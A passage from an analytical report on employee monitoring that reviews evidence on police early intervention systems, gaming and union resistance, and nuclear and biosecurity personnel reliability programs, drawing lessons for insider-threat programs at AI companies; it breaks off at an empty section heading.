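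*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) analyzed records of more than 2,000 Phoenix officers from 2016 to 2020 using an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after a change. Problem behavior did not fall significantly when the system began. The thresholds for flagging officers were also poor at identifying those who would cause trouble, so the lack of a significant drop may be due more to poor flagging than to the help that followed.

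An older study of 94 agencies, described by the Council on Criminal Justice, found no significant change in the average rate of complaints about force after the agencies adopted an early warning system. In Los Angeles, researchers found that uses of force dropped as soon as the city's system started in 2007, then slowly rose again, while complaints dropped and kept falling. But Worden and colleagues note that the Los Angeles study had no comparison series, so other changes in the department could explain both results.

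The Los Angeles researchers also looked at individual patrol officers after a flag. They found no change in force or complaints over about four months, and slightly less force but slightly more complaints after a year. They treated every flag as an intervention, although most led to no action, so their analysis could hide a real benefit. If a quarter of flags lead to a talk and each talk cuts an officer's use of force by 20%, the average fall across all flagged officers is only 5%.

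### The Seattle trial

The best evidence about talking to officers comes from *Promoting Officer Integrity Through Early Engagements and Procedural Justice* (Owens, Weisburd and colleagues, 2016), a randomized trial with the Seattle police. A model scored each dispatch by recent events nearby, such as calls involving firearms or people in mental distress, and by the officer's sick days, overtime and second jobs. Every two weeks for about six months in 2013, the researchers took the officers with the highest-scoring dispatches in each precinct, regardless of past misconduct, and randomly assigned some of them to a meeting with their sergeant.

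The sergeant asked about a recent and often routine encounter with the public: what the officer had expected to find, what they saw on arrival, and whether they would do anything differently. The sergeant asked open questions, let the officer set the pace, and ended by asking the officer to critique how the sergeant had run the meeting. The idea was that officers who experienced a fair hearing would be more likely to give one to the public. The department held 221 of these meetings, with a lieutenant present to make sure the sergeant followed the method.

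In the week after a meeting, officers were about 26% less likely than the comparison group to end an incident with an arrest. Over six weeks, the difference was 12%, which is only about one percentage point because most incidents don't end in arrest. The officers did not withdraw from their work. Owens and colleagues could rule out a drop of more than about 8% over six weeks in any of the study's measures of activity, including how many incidents officers attended and how many they initiated.

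The results for force are less clear. Over six weeks, officers who had the meeting were involved in about 60% fewer use-of-force incidents, but if the meeting had no effect, there would still be a 13% chance of a difference that large. Over the whole study period, the report's abstract gives the reduction as more than 50% and its executive summary as more than 30%. The results for complaints were consistent with anything from a 70% fall to a 90% rise.

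CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that evaluates crime and justice programs, rates the Seattle meetings "No Effects." It relies on a later journal version of the study and counts the six-week fall in force as statistically significant, but not the six-week fall in arrests. The 2016 report had stronger evidence for the fall in arrests than for the fall in force over the same period. Neither result is very secure, because which one is stronger depends on the version of the analysis. The rating is still harsh for a trial that found some benefit at little cost, but it is a useful correction to summaries that mention only the large percentages.

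Fewer arrests and uses of force also do not necessarily mean less misconduct. Complaints are a closer measure of misconduct, but the trial's results on complaints were inconclusive.

The trial tested the meeting, not a system for flagging officers. Owens and colleagues found that the effect on arrests was larger among officers with lower risk scores, which gives some reason to doubt that the highest-risk people benefit most from a talk. The lower-risk officers may have responded more because they handled less serious incidents and had more freedom to choose how to end them. Some officers did not understand why they were there and asked why they were "discussing small stuff". A meeting that follows a flag will need a clearer explanation, since these meetings caused confusion even though nobody intended them as criticism.

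Arnold Ventures' *Promoting Procedurally Just Decision Making by Police* describes a randomized replication at several sites, scheduled for 2023 to 2025. Arnold Ventures' *Can Procedural Justice Help Police Boost Morale and Improve Public Trust?* names Tulsa and Anaheim as the first two sites and describes monthly meetings between officers and supervisors. A larger trial could help show whether the fall in use of force was real.

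### What an AI company could offer a flagged employee

Russek and Fitzpatrick argue that the right support depends on the cause of the problem, and that a department cannot fairly punish someone for a prediction. An AI company could likewise start with a conversation about a specific event. Suppose its system flags an engineer for copying training code to a personal drive at two in the morning. If the engineer has been covering for two absent colleagues before a launch, the company can change the on-call schedule, give the engineer time off and offer confidential counseling. If the engineer used the personal drive because the approved transfer tool is too slow, the company can explain the rule and fix the tool, which would also stop others from doing the same.

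Counseling is more likely to help if the counselor doesn't work for the insider-threat team. People under strain are often slow to seek help even when they don't have to worry about who employs the counselor. In a survey of Dallas police cited by Russek and Fitzpatrick, 26% of officers reported current symptoms of mental illness, and only 17% of those had sought care in the past year. Being flagged can also add to the strain. Chicago reportedly dropped an early system after two years because officers felt it targeted them unfairly and led to hostile questioning. An AI company could avoid some of this by offering counseling and lighter schedules to all staff, flagged or not.

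The company should expect many flagged employees to improve whether or not it helps them. To find out whether its talks with them work, it could randomly choose half of the people flagged for careless handling of data, talk to them at once, and talk to the rest three months later. It would then compare how often each group broke the rules during those three months. Unapproved file transfers may be common enough for this to work, at least at a large company, but theft of model weights is too rare. If only five of 5,000 employees would steal or sabotage something in a year, no realistic trial could show whether a talk had stopped one of them.

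Support makes most sense when the problem is stress or carelessness, because the employee usually wants the same outcome as the company. For example, a tired engineer wants to rest, and a careless one doesn't want to lose a laptop with code on it. An employee with a grievance may be harder to help, but a fair hearing could still settle the dispute before they do any damage.

If an engineer has been recruited as a spy, a friendly talk would give them a chance to offer a plausible excuse and learn what triggered the flag. Counseling would not remove the money or loyalty behind the spying. If someone appears from the logs to be collecting material they have no reason to have, the company should investigate before talking to them, and block further transfers if it can. Often the company won't know at first whether it is dealing with a spy or an exhausted employee. It can still check whether any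 files have left its systems before arranging the conversation, then ask about the event without explaining how it noticed.

An employee being threatened by a foreign state is a partial exception. For example, an engineer may want a way out after the security police visit their parents. If the company has promised legal help and continued pay to staff who report such pressure, the engineer has a reason to come forward before copying anything.

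## Gaming, protective supervisors and union resistance

Once people know which events a monitoring system counts, they can lower their numbers without behaving better. Police officers can make fewer arrests, and a sergeant can turn away a complaint or dismiss a flag on a friend. A department can let its system lapse while listing it among its reforms. Inspectors have documented lenient supervisors and idle systems in detail. There is much less evidence that officers do less work to avoid flags, although unions and supervisors often raise this fear.

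### Doing less to avoid a flag

The night-shift officer in the earlier example makes 24 arrests in 90 days and has about a 12% chance of a flag for using force three times. If the officer makes a third fewer arrests, or 16, the chance of a flag falls by nearly two-thirds, to about 4%. The officer is still just as likely to use force in any given arrest, but a department that counted only flags would think its system was working.

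When Los Angeles started a $35 million tracking system in July 2005, a lawyer for the police union, Gary Ingemunson, told the Associated Press that its message to officers was "stay in the middle of the pack." He warned that officers worried about being flagged might hesitate when their lives were in danger. Union lawyers also argued that bad officers could cut back just enough to escape notice. These were predictions, because the system had only just started.

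Worden and colleagues heard similar worries in some of their 62 interviews at six police agencies. But the interviewees were supervisors, commanders and internal affairs staff, who were mostly describing how others might react. Russek and Fitzpatrick treat the effect as a logical possibility that needs testing.

The few measurements give mixed results. Arrests fell somewhat more among officers sent on the four-day course than among the officers they were matched with, but Worden and colleagues found little sign of this in the three agencies they studied later. In Oriskany, arrests fell by 19% among officers who had an intervention and by 41% among similar officers who did not. In Potsdam, arrests fell slightly more in the intervention group (31% against 26%), but traffic and other citations fell less. In Chester, stops rose in every group.

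These comparisons could easily miss officers holding back to avoid a flag, which is what unions fear. The matched officers worked under the same thresholds as the flagged officers, so if the whole department was holding back, the two groups would look alike. Officers who avoided a flag this way would never have entered the flagged group. The studies are better evidence that intervention doesn't make officers hold back than that the threat of intervention has no effect.

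Less activity can also be an improvement. Officer-initiated stops tend to be more confrontational than responses to calls from the public, and some may be unnecessary. To tell whether a department has lost useful work, someone has to look at which stops and arrests have disappeared.

### Incidents that never enter the record

Chicago police policy required supervisors to record complaints from the public and forward them to the city agency that investigated them, but the U.S. Department of Justice found in a 2017 report that supervisors often did not. In one case, two teenage boys and their mothers told a sergeant that an officer had slammed one of the boys to the ground and shoved a gun in his face. The sergeant refused to report it. The mothers went to the agency themselves, and the officer was eventually disciplined, but the agency did not sustain the allegations against the sergeant.

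In 1998, Human Rights Watch's *Shielded from Justice* had already described a Chicago sergeant who talked to people making complaints to decide whether their complaints were good. Neither investigation could establish how many complaints the police turned away, because unrecorded complaints are hard to count.

These cases also do not show that monitoring caused the underreporting. Chicago's system flagged so few officers that avoiding flags is very unlikely to have been the sergeants' main motive. Supervisors told federal investigators that they wanted to avoid conflict with people they worked with every day. A system that attached consequences to each complaint would give them another reason to underreport.

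Complaints can also go missing through ordinary procedure. In Oriskany, precinct supervisors investigated an unknown number of complaints without notifying internal affairs, so those complaints never received a tracking number. Potsdam lets the public complain to a civilian authority instead, and its policy requires staff to record every complaint wherever it arrives. This makes it harder for a sergeant to keep complaints off an officer's record.

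Underreporting is particularly misleading because it affects both the flags and the misconduct records used to judge whether they work. If supervisors start turning away a third of complaints when a system begins, both will fall. An evaluator using only those records could easily conclude that the system had reduced misconduct, even if conduct had not changed.

### Supervisors who protect their officers

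A Chicago deputy chief told the Justice Department that the police had a culture "where we are people's friends rather than supervisors." A lieutenant said supervisors worried about giving an officer a bad employment record. Some officers had a powerful protector, and colleagues described these officers as having "a phone call." Supervisors thought disciplining such an officer would be useless and might damage their own careers.

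These accounts come from interviews, but one case was recorded on video. The video shows an officer pushing a man he had handcuffed against a car, cursing and threatening him, while the man repeatedly complains that the handcuffs hurt. The officer's lieutenant watched it and recommended a response short of discipline. He wrote that the video showed no known complaints by the man, which investigators called "patently false." The officer had received three other complaints of excessive force in the previous year and a half, and nobody had referred him to the department's intervention program.

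Chicago enrolled only 38 officers in that program between January 2010 and July 2016. Over almost the same period, 1,627 members of the police department had five or more misconduct complaints, and 350 of them had at least ten. Even if all 38 were among those 1,627, the program reached only about 2% of them. Many of the complaints may have been unfounded, but the Justice Department concluded that Chicago should have enrolled substantially more officers.

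Protective supervisors explain only part of the gap. There were only nine officers whom the system flagged as eligible and commanders declined to recommend. Far more never reached that stage, partly because the rules excluded most unproven complaints and partly because nobody checked whether supervisors were making referrals. Sergeants were also overworked (by one account, they oversaw as many as 24 officers), so some of what looked like favoritism was probably neglect.

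The obvious remedy is to have someone more distant review the flags, but that person can miss changes a supervisor would see. Supervisors told Worden and colleagues that they noticed when a normally outgoing officer became withdrawn or stopped eating with the rest of the shift, which no database records. Baltimore gives the decision to a central unit instead of the immediate supervisor. Yet the unit's commander has praised its detectives for often knowing the flagged officers personally, so a reviewer from another office may also be a friend.

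Worden and colleagues favor splitting the review work. A central reviewer would dismiss clear false alarms and consult the supervisor about doubtful cases, and someone more senior would check the decisions. The supervisor could then explain an odd record but not dismiss it.

### Systems kept for show

The New Orleans police program that seemed successful in the 1990s later fell out of use. By 2011, the Justice Department had found that it "essentially exists in name only," according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Hot Air's *Can big data stop bad cops?* (2016). Officers mocked it and considered a place on its list a "badge of honor." According to the same reporting, the Justice Department told police in Harvey, Illinois, to adopt a system after accusations of excessive force, but that system logged lateness and grooming violations and not lawsuits alleging abuse.

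Worden and colleagues found that all three systems praised in the first national study later stopped working. Miami-Dade had no system by 2007. Minneapolis appears to have started again in 2009, but a federal review in 2015 found gaps and uneven use. New Orleans spent $4 million on a replacement under a court-supervised agreement with the federal government.

The survey also shows that a department's own description of its system can be unreliable. Of 274 agencies that had reported having a system in 2007 and answered the survey in 2014, 31 said they didn't have one, including one that said its system had "faded into obscurity." Twelve of the 31 said the earlier answer had been a mistake, four had never put their system into practice, and four had discontinued it.

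Showing that an early warning system doesn't work is much easier than showing that the department never intended it to work. Some of the people Worden and colleagues interviewed believed their departments had adopted a system to appease outsiders. In Los Angeles, a 1996 review found the existing system ineffective, and the department obtained $175,000 in federal money to improve it. Several years later, it had spent none of it. Oakland, by contrast, spent about $6 million on a system that failed to capture arrests for six weeks in 2017 and could not produce alerts based on them. That looks more like bad engineering than pretense, but the officers it should have flagged still went unnoticed.

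### Chicago's prediction tool

In the early 1990s, Chicago's police department relied on supervisors to pick out officers who might need help. The police union, the Fraternal Order of Police, filed a grievance arguing that this method was subjective and inconsistent, according to *We Now Have Algorithms To Predict Police Misconduct* (2016), a FiveThirtyEight article. Partly in response, the department bought BrainMaker, a program for building neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. The department announced the project in July 1994.

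The department trained the program on the records of nearly 200 officers who had been dismissed or had resigned under investigation, then compared those records with those of 12,500 serving officers. *Neural nets make Chicago blues see red* (Helmore, 1996) reports that the records covered age, race, sex, traffic accidents, lost badges or weapons, sick leave and insubordination. *Neural Network Red-Flags Police Officers With Potential For Misconduct*, by the software's maker, California Scientific, also lists education and marital status. FiveThirtyEight reports that the program rated officers as riskier if they had recently divorced or fallen into serious debt.

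The program listed 91 officers, about half of whom were already in counseling. (FiveThirtyEight puts the list at about 200, possibly confusing it with the group of officers used for training.) The head of internal affairs was delighted, but the overlap is weak evidence of accuracy because the counseling program was for officers with past misconduct. The software may have found people the department already knew about. Helmore and California Scientific do not say how many of the others later got into trouble.

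This program learned from dismissals decided by people who could hold personal grudges, so it could have repeated their biases, even though California Scientific argued that software holds no grudges. Including race among the inputs made it easier to repeat those biases.

The union's president, Bill Nolan, called the idea "ludicrous" and suggested giving the software to detectives so that they could solve all the murders. He also said the department was punishing officers for things they had not yet done. After the protests, the department promised that being listed would not lead to discipline, and its internal affairs chief said officers could refuse to take part without consequences. But officials had called listed officers in for questioning that the union considered adversarial, and those officers had little reason to believe they were being offered help. Accounts differ on whether human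 resources or internal affairs asked the questions.

The program produced reports every three months from early 1995 to mid-1996, when the department stopped using it. In 2017, the Justice Department wrote that the city had abandoned a promising tool after two years and that all its data and reports "went missing," so nobody can check either side's claims about the program's accuracy. According to Human Rights Watch, lawyers for people suing the police alleged that an internal affairs sergeant had deleted the lists of officers once the lawyers began asking for them. Nobody has proved this, but a list of officers whom a department considers risky is useful to anyone suing it.

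The program that remained enrolled 38 officers in six and a half years. The Justice Department cites a 2007 study that found nearly 90% of Chicago officers with multiple complaints had never been flagged. BrainMaker's developer also told FiveThirtyEight that interest from other police departments dropped quickly after the union's objections became public.

### What unions object to

The Chicago union opposed both the supervisors' judgments and the software meant to replace them, perhaps partly because it would have opposed any system. But most flags for serious misconduct are wrong, and a union's job is to represent the people wrongly flagged as well as the others.

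Someone who is flagged can get a bad reputation that lasts longer than the flag. Ingemunson asked how often the Los Angeles system could flag an officer "before they slow you down, transfer you, and you get a bad reputation." Some police managers shared this concern and told Worden and colleagues that showing flagged names to a department's most senior people could unfairly hurt an officer's chances of promotion.

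Unions also suspect that the help these programs offer is really discipline. Los Angeles officials said that most flagged officers would face no consequences and that some might receive commendations. Yet the city's agreement with the federal government called for supervisors to use the system's reports in performance evaluations and transfer decisions. Officers enrolled in Chicago's program had to undergo a physical examination that included a drug test. Worden and colleagues acknowledge that an officer who has broken no rule could reasonably see an unwelcome intervention as unjustified punishment.

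The complaint about bad data is easy to verify. A Chicago commander showed federal investigators an officer whom the department's dashboard had marked in red for using force in 50% of arrests, though the officer had made only two. The commander agreed that intervention was probably inappropriate, but he had no guidance on how to respond to a red mark and didn't know what percentage triggered one.

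A prediction about an officer's future conduct is harder to dispute than an accusation of past misconduct, especially if the software can't show how it reached its result, as critics said of BrainMaker. If there is no separate appeal process, officers can challenge a prediction only through the union's grievance procedure. A mayoral task force found that Chicago removed some officers from its intervention program after the union filed a grievance, and that the city never followed a commission's recommendation to expand the program.

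Union contracts can also limit what a system uses. The Justice Department found that contracts and department policy together kept Chicago from considering much of an officer's record. The dashboard could not keep allegations more than five years old, and the intervention programs generally ignored complaints that investigators had neither proved nor disproved. The later Chicago study found that such complaints help predict misconduct, though a single one is a poor reason to punish anyone. A reasonable compromise would let a department use them to decide whom to offer help, but not for discipline or promotion. The union would need some way to verify that the department complied.

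Charlotte tried harder to win officers over before it built its prediction model. At a city council meeting in June 2015, one member worried about "upsetting the troops" and another called the use of individual officers' data an invasion of privacy. Kerr Putney, the incoming police chief, promised the department would not use the system for retribution. The researchers went on patrol with officers, interviewed them and held focus groups. Denver had gone further by putting union officials on the board that reviewed its flags.

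Unlike many systems, Charlotte's went into use, but consultation may not be the reason, since the department had volunteered for the project. Chicago began working with University of Chicago researchers on a new system in 2016, and the Justice Department noted that the unions had not yet been involved. The Chicago Justice Project, an advocacy group, later dismissed the city's Officer Support System as the latest version of a failed system.

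### The bargaining power of AI staff

AI researchers mostly have no union to file a grievance for them, but they can resign, join a rival or write an open letter. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within days, the company reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. The dispute was not about monitoring, but it showed that a company has little power to resist staff who are ready to leave together.

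Most disputes over monitoring would involve one person, and individual bargaining power is very uneven. A famous researcher can threaten to leave over an intrusive questionnaire, but a contractor who labels data or an engineer whose visa depends on the job can't. A police union contract gives a flagged officer the same protection whether or not the chief values them. Without a union contract, an AI company could end up with strict rules for replaceable staff and exceptions for the people who know the most.

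Managers have reason to grant those exceptions. If a model launch depends on one engineer, the engineer's manager will be inclined to accept any plausible explanation for an unusual download. The manager may well be right, and may be the only person who understands the work. The split that Worden and colleagues recommend for the police would suit this situation. The manager would explain the download, and someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch would decide whether the explanation is good enough.

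AI company staff might avoid flags by doing less of their work, as police officers can by making fewer arrests, and the harm could be greater. A safety evaluator who expects to be flagged for typing alarming requests may run fewer tests and miss a dangerous ability in a model. An engineer who sends a file to the wrong place may not report it if the mistake will count toward a risk score. A company could encourage prompt reports by leaving honest, self-reported mistakes out of the score, while still investigating what happened to the file.

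Some staff may want more security, as some OpenAI employees reportedly did. Those who worry about theft might accept close monitoring of access to model weights but object to a review of their debts or private messages. Police unions likewise objected to particular features, such as hostile interviews and unreliable data, as well as to the idea of being watched.

A company also has to decide how much to tell staff about the thresholds that trigger a review. Flagged employees need to know what the company thinks happened so they can dispute it, but a spy who knew the exact thresholds could stay below them. Baltimore's 2018 policy lists the kinds of events that can lead to an alert but not the thresholds, although the unit's commander had published one threshold two years earlier. An AI company could do the same. It could also promise to tell flagged employees which event prompted the review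 and let them respond, once it has ruled out a theft in progress.

Before setting any limits, the company could ask engineers which strange-looking actions are part of an ordinary week, much as the Charlotte researchers asked officers about their shifts. One of those engineers might be the person the company is looking for, so someone outside the group should choose the final limits.

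## Personnel reliability programs for nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Unlike police departments, nuclear weapons programs remove people from their duties as soon as someone doubts their reliability. These programs have run for decades, but there is little evidence that they stop harmful insiders. When the US government considered a similar program for scientists who handle dangerous pathogens, its advisers recommended against it because they found so little evidence that such programs work.

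### Which nuclear posts need certification

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, divides sensitive posts into critical and controlled. People in critical posts, such as bomber and missile crews, control the codes, can help cause a launch, or have both access to a weapon and the knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed. People in controlled posts either guard weapons or have access without that knowledge, like the crane operators who move them.

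Clerks and cooks in the same unit do not need certification. People who work near a weapon do not need it either if a certified person who could recognize an unauthorized act is watching them. Officials must keep the number of certified posts to the minimum the mission needs, and they review the list every year.

### How the Defense Department certifies someone

When the Air Force wants to assign a sergeant to maintain nuclear missiles, a critical post, investigators check the sergeant's background for a Top Secret clearance. A controlled post needs only a Secret clearance. The investigation is repeated every five years. Specially trained medical staff review the sergeant's health records and arrange a mental health consultation if needed. The sergeant also takes a drug test.

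The certifying official must have enough personal contact with the sergeant to keep judging them later. The official reads the sergeant's personnel file and interviews them, partly to explain that they must report their own problems and those of colleagues. The manual lists circumstances that count against a candidate, such as unpaid debts, dishonesty or heavy drinking, and others that count in their favor, such as a debt that came from a medical emergency. It sets no score or threshold, and the official is expected to make "an overall common sense judgment."

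This lets the official treat a debt from a divorce differently from a debt from gambling, which a simple count of events cannot do. But two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same record, and it would be hard to show which was right.

If the unit can't wait for the background investigation, the official may certify the sergeant provisionally. The sergeant's access badge then shows the provisional status, and two people with that status can't form a two-person team.

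### Observation, suspension and removal

After certification, the official has to observe the sergeant frequently and consider behavior both on and off duty. The sergeant agrees to let officials review medical, police and employment records and credit reports. If the sergeant has spent time where nobody in the program could observe them, the official does extra checks, such as another interview or drug test.

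Medical staff decide which health information the official needs. For example, if a sergeant has confidentially reported a sexual assault and the effects might impair their work, medical staff can recommend a suspension without revealing what happened.

A suspension takes the sergeant off nuclear duties without starting the removal process. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. Suspected suicidal behavior or any alcohol-related incident always leads to a suspension.

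Decertification goes on the person's permanent record. The certifying official gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews every case. Some findings make decertification mandatory, including drug dealing, failure to complete alcohol treatment, or ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks. The same list includes the official's "loss of confidence" in the person, which makes the possible grounds almost unlimited. A decertified person can return once the cause has gone, but only if the head of their service or agency approves. Someone decertified for an alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare.

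### The Energy Department's program

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining the weapons, merged two older programs into one in 2004. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers people who work with nuclear explosives or the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, as well as people who know the weak points in how the department protects these in transit. The program's checks are more frequent than the Pentagon's, and its appeal process is more formal.

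| | Defense Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecks | Background investigation every five years, with observation in between | Full recertification every year |
| Psychological check | Consultation if health records suggest a need | Standard test at the start and every third year; interview every year |
| Alcohol | Suspension after an incident | Random tests at least once a year |
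| Hallucinogens | No past use of any drug that could cause flashbacks | No use in the past five years, and no flashbacks from earlier use |
| Challenging a removal | Review by a more senior official; each service sets any further procedure | Hearing before an administrative judge, then appeal to an under secretary |

Before the psychological assessment, the employer must give the psychologist an analysis of what the job requires. The test screens for psychiatric problems and for tendencies that could impair someone's reliability or judgment. In the interview, the psychologist can adapt the questions to the person's answers. The psychologist may give the results only to the program's doctors, who then advise management on whether the person is fit for the work. Even if the test is good at detecting illness, it could miss a healthy, disciplined person who intends to steal.

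The program is intrusive. Staff must immediately report any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment, and must see a program doctor or psychologist after five consecutive days of sick leave. Supervisors must report signs as vague as moodiness or appearing unusually stressed. The rules require any doubt about a person to be resolved against them.

When the department temporarily removes someone from the work, they receive written notice within five business days, and the removal alone is not a reason to cut their pay. If the senior federal manager at the site then revokes their certification, they have 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing. At the hearing they can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. To win, they generally have to show that the decision was clearly wrong, and the judge ignores evidence that they have since reformed.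 The manager may withhold parts of the report that explains the decision. This process should catch plain mistakes, but it heavily favors the department.

In May, the Department of Energy (2026) published a measure that would make the rules expire after five years unless the department extends them. The measure was due to take effect on July 13. It is part of a wider effort to put expiry dates on energy regulations, many of which would expire after only one year.

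### What a decertification count means

Each part of the Defense Department that runs a program reports annually how many people it certified and decertified. The manual's recommended form sorts decertifications into nine reasons: personal conduct, mental disorders, other medical conditions, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and security violations. The form has no line for misuse of computer systems, although the manual treats that as a separate concern. It also has no place to record whether the person was planning harm.

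A service can't count every decertification as a threat stopped. Suppose it has 10,000 certified people and decertifies 300 of them in a year. If one of the 10,000 would have sabotaged a weapon, the 300 include at most one saboteur and quite possibly none. Removing the others may still have been right, because a technician who drinks on duty can damage a weapon without meaning to.

The 300 removals don't show that the program failed, either, because people divorce, fall ill or start drinking after they take the job, and the program keeps checking them to detect such changes. If the count drops to 150 the next year, the staff may have fewer problems, but commanders may also have become more lenient, or staff may have become better at hiding their problems.

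Decertification counts can also change because the rules do. The Department of the Navy once abolished the category of temporary decertification, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* revised its procedures so that officials could decide cases more efficiently. A commander can also transfer a troubled sergeant to a job that doesn't require certification, such as one in the motor pool. Certification then ends automatically, so the case may never be added to the decertification count.

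Officials should be more willing to remove people when removal does those people little harm. In a policy since replaced, the Department of Defense (2012) said that losing certification was neither a punishment nor a basis for discipline, and did not necessarily make someone unsuitable for other work. People who lose certification may still feel punished, because the loss is permanently recorded.

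### Why organizations miss insiders

Certification does not guarantee that people will follow the program's rules. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, airmen trusted with guarding nuclear missiles used illegal drugs. The program failed by its own standards, though the drug use doesn't mean that any of the airmen would have misused a weapon.

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected serious failures from nuclear sites, armies, intelligence agencies and banks. They found that organizations proud of their carefully screened staff tend to assume insider threats happen elsewhere. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen arrested in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda, had worked at five US nuclear power plants. He had called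 non-Muslim coworkers "infidels," but apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to report suspicious behavior.

The Army's handling of Nidal Hasan is the most detailed case. Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009 after spending years openly defending suicide bombers. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, the Army was short of officers with his skills, and some colleagues feared that others would see any action as discrimination against a Muslim. Officers at his previous post also knew that another post would soon have to deal with him, a practice the Army calls "packaged for export." Detailed files stayed at each base and were destroyed when an officer moved on, while the formal evaluations that followed Hasan were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each thought the other was monitoring his messages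 to a suspected terrorist.

An AI company could easily repeat this. A manager with doubts about an engineer might give them a friendly review and support their move to another team, which would see only the review. The company could reduce the risk by keeping serious concerns in a file that moves with the engineer, but any unfounded concerns in the file would also reach the new team.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or coworker. As with debt, the figure means little without a count of the harmless employees who did the same. Bunn and Sagan also explain why colleagues keep quiet. Reporting someone takes effort and may cause trouble for the person who reports, while keeping quiet usually has no consequences for that person. This explanation is more useful than the 97% figure because it doesn't depend on how well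 odd behavior predicts sabotage.

Some security failures have little to do with anyone's character, and certifying each guard as sober and stable would not prevent them. In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the defenses of the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently grown tired of responding. Years earlier, an inspector general had found that managers at the site's security contractor told guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor had earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such tests.

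Insiders can also learn how to avoid the checks. Robert Hanssen, the FBI spy, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation, and he avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph. Coercion is even harder to screen for, because a background check can't reveal that someone will obey a kidnapper to save their family. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland held the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly.

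Bunn and Sagan's cases show that an employer can have plenty of information about someone and still not act on it. In the Hasan case, more monitoring would not have helped much. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often reliability programs fail or how many attacks they have prevented.

### The anthrax letters and the case against Bruce Ivins

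In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. The spores infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him.

Bunn and Sagan judge that the best available evidence points to Ivins. They believe he wanted to renew interest in the anthrax threat, which would have brought attention and money to his work, and that he probably didn't intend to kill anyone. If so, screening for disloyalty or terrorist ties would have missed that motive. An AI company should take the possibility seriously, because a researcher convinced that the public underestimates a danger might be tempted to demonstrate it.

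The case led officials to ask whether scientists who handle dangerous pathogens needed a program like the nuclear one. These scientists resemble AI company staff more closely than missile crews do, because many work in open institutions, collaborate with colleagues abroad and could pursue other careers.

Scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens already faced some screening. After 2001, Congress expanded the controls on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as dangerous. Anyone who wanted unescorted access to them had to pass a federal security risk assessment, which covered criminal records, drug use, terrorist ties, immigration status and certain mental health history. Scientists had to renew the assessment every five years, and the FBI received an automatic notice if police arrested an approved person between renewals.

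### What the biosecurity board recommended

*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, advised against a national reliability program "at this time." The board, which advises the US government, wanted to strengthen the existing assessment instead, partly by covering suspected domestic terrorists more fully and checking foreign staff as rigorously as Americans. It also recommended shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk. Laboratories could still set up their own reliability programs, and the board asked those that did to measure the costs and results.

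The board found no persuasive evidence that psychological tests could predict who would become an insider threat. It accepted that a battery of tests can often detect major mental illness, which makes testing reasonable for airline pilots and for people who work under severe stress with the deadliest pathogens. Subtler problems were harder to detect, and the board thought identifying malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Most universities also had no staff or procedures to run the tests.

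The board was just as skeptical of other checks. Debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might make a scientist easier to coerce, but the board knew of no objective way to measure the risk they posed. It called credit checks essentially meaningless for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. Medical examinations could show whether someone could work safely in a protective suit, but there was no evidence that they would stop an insider.

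The board also worried that a national program might push talented young scientists into other fields and some of the research to countries with looser rules. It suggested that heavy security could increase the risk of an insider attack by isolating the remaining researchers from other scientists.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had little more evidence for these predictions than others had for screening. It preferred to rely on engaged leaders and close teams, mainly because many of the people it consulted said these worked best. But members of a close team may be slow to report a friend. The board called the insider risk "quite small based on history," but there had been very few cases, and one of them had killed five people.

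Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the federal assessment, which the board took as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people. The failure rate would also be low if most applicants had always been suitable, or if the assessment rarely caught the unsuitable ones. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major US terrorism and espionage cases had passed screening. The anthrax case had prompted the question put to the board, but the board gave its advice without being briefed on what the investigation had found about personnel reliability.

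The FBI had already begun checking approved scientists against its databases about every six months, and the board wanted to make this a formal requirement. In 2012 the government chose a middle course. It placed the most dangerous agents in a top tier and required laboratories that hold them to assess people's suitability before granting them access and to keep assessing it afterward. Laboratories have considerable freedom in how they do this.

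The board had also heard objections to controls that don't depend on judging character. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* lists a general lack of support for a two-person rule among the themes of the 2009 consultation. Scientists who resist being judged may therefore also resist measures that apply to everyone.

### What an AI company could copy

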